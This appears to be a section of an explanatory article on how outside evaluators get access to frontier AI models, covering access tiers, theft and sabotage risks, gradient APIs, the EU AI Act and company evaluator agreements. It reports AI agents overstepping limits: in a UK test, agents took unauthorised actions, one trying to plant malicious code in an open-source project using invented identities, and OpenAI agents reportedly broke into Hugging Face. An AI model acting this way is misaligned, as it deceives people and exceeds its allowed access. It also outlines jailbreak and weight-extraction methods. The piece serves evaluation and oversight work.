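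As with other tampering, a successful latent-space attack doesn't prove that a prompt could cause the same behavior, and interpretability is still imperfect. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

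### Three levels of access

"Special access" can mean anything from an early login to a full set of internal documents. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before, so that companies and evaluators can say which they mean.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, full reasoning, filters that testers can switch off | Fine-tuning, logprobs, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function, full access to the filters |
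| Information | System prompt, how the safeguards work, sensitive topics in the training data | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests, settings used to run the model | Full internal reports, filter thresholds, details of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1, which is labeled black-box, gives testers far more access than a customer gets. With AL2, testers would need much less repeated sampling, because logprobs often let them read the probability of the first agreeing word from a single reply.

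Charnock and colleagues connect the levels to the Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term. In their reading, AL1 is today's best practice, AL2 is the state of the art and AL3 goes beyond it. They think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. They admit that others may read the Code differently.

Measured on their scale, real access is also uneven. The institutes' work with Anthropic included filter scores, which belong to AL2, but the published list doesn't include logprobs or fine-tuning. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer than AL3 requires, but the testers spent that time on a series of changing prototypes rather than one finished system. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access often can't replace another. For example, an evaluator who can only send queries will find a backdoor very hard to detect, even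 with the full training data.

### What could go wrong

The main objection to deeper access is that it could help someone steal or sabotage the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) held workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. They set out these risks and rate how much each kind of access adds to each one. The table covers three of these kinds of access.

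| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Copying the developer's methods | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
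| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not rated | High |

The authors consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. This includes fine-tuning, which Che and colleagues found to be the most informative test of what a model can still do. A developer can reduce the danger by letting evaluators fine-tune only an isolated copy, and Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation.

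Their best example of a leak involving outside researchers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had handed out copies of the weights, which an evaluation doesn't require. Most of their other examples, such as stolen logins for a sales chatbot, don't involve evaluators. They describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google, which has a commercial interest in limiting access, supported the project.

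Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own staff may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another and new employees bring their knowledge with them. Financial auditors routinely see secret information under confidentiality rules and laws against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who tests several companies' models could unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

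The RUSI report focuses more on human attackers and human mistakes than on what the model itself might do. The model's own behaviour became a practical problem in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing models' hacking ability with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. One agent tried to place malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. Switching off safeguards lets testers see what a model can do, but it also makes a badly isolated test dangerous to people outside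 it.

### Gradients without the weights

An evaluator can use gradients without a copy of the weights. In one possible design, the evaluator sends a prompt and a target reply to the developer's server, which computes the gradient and returns it. GCG would need one such query per step, plus a way to score its candidate prompts.

This would still leak something. A language model first looks up each token in a table *E*, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The gradient that GCG uses at position *i* is

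$$\nabla_{x_i}L=E\,h_i,\qquad E\in\mathbb{R}^{v\times d}$$

where *x_i* marks which token stands at that position and *h_i* is a list of only *d* numbers. The result may have 100,000 entries, but it always comes from the same *d* columns. Someone who collected enough of these results could work out *d* and recover the table up to an unknown transformation, much as Carlini and colleagues did with the last layer of OpenAI's models. A server could leak less by returning only the names of the most promising replacement tokens, which is all that GCG uses. That would not help with latent-space attacks, which need the activations.

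Casper and colleagues describe other compromises. In one, evaluators write their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then send the code to the developer to run on the real one. This keeps the weights on the company's servers, but the evaluators have to trust the company to run the code faithfully. Another, more flexible than an API, would bring evaluators to a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work, but considered it unfeasible in 2025.

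Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner, could let developers and outside evaluators work together without showing each other everything. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient on very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which results are safe to share. Releasing a few weights may do little harm, but releasing the product of weights and activations could let someone rebuild part of the model. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

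### Laws and promises

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to evaluate closed models. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention gradients or weights in this context, so evaluators' access to them will depend on what the Commission requests.

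In the United States, access is still voluntary. In September 2026, several large AI companies signed a White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to bring evaluators inside their companies.

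Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The company plans two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish.

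METR could run gradient attacks without knowing the architecture if Anthropic's internal tools allowed it, but not knowing it would make a full white-box evaluation difficult. METR's main task is also broader, since it assesses the company's risks and practices in general, and resistance to jailbreaks is only one part of that.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners, which include METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so this may change. Goodfire specialises in reading models' internal activations, which would be hard without some access to them.

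Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of access matters because evaluators used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a final test could not have caught the incident. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

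### Who sets the terms

A company can end a voluntary testing arrangement whenever it wants. Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5, but did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times reporting that Ticong summarises. UK AISI could still examine the model later, but by then its findings could not change the safeguards before release.

Money and contracts can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they examine. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Two of three employees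 whom OpenAI dismissed in October said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reports.

Companies can also influence what the public reads. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some of that information would help readers judge a result. To repeat a jailbreak, for instance, another tester would need to know how it got past the filter, but so would a criminal. When UK AISI announced its 2025 work with the two companies, it referred readers to their blog posts for the findings.

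Outsiders usually can't repeat such a test, since the prototypes no longer exist and the access was never public. The closest substitute would be a test by a second institute with the same access. CAISI and UK AISI both attacked the Constitutional Classifiers, but Anthropic combines their findings in a single list, so readers can't tell whether the two teams found the same weaknesses independently.
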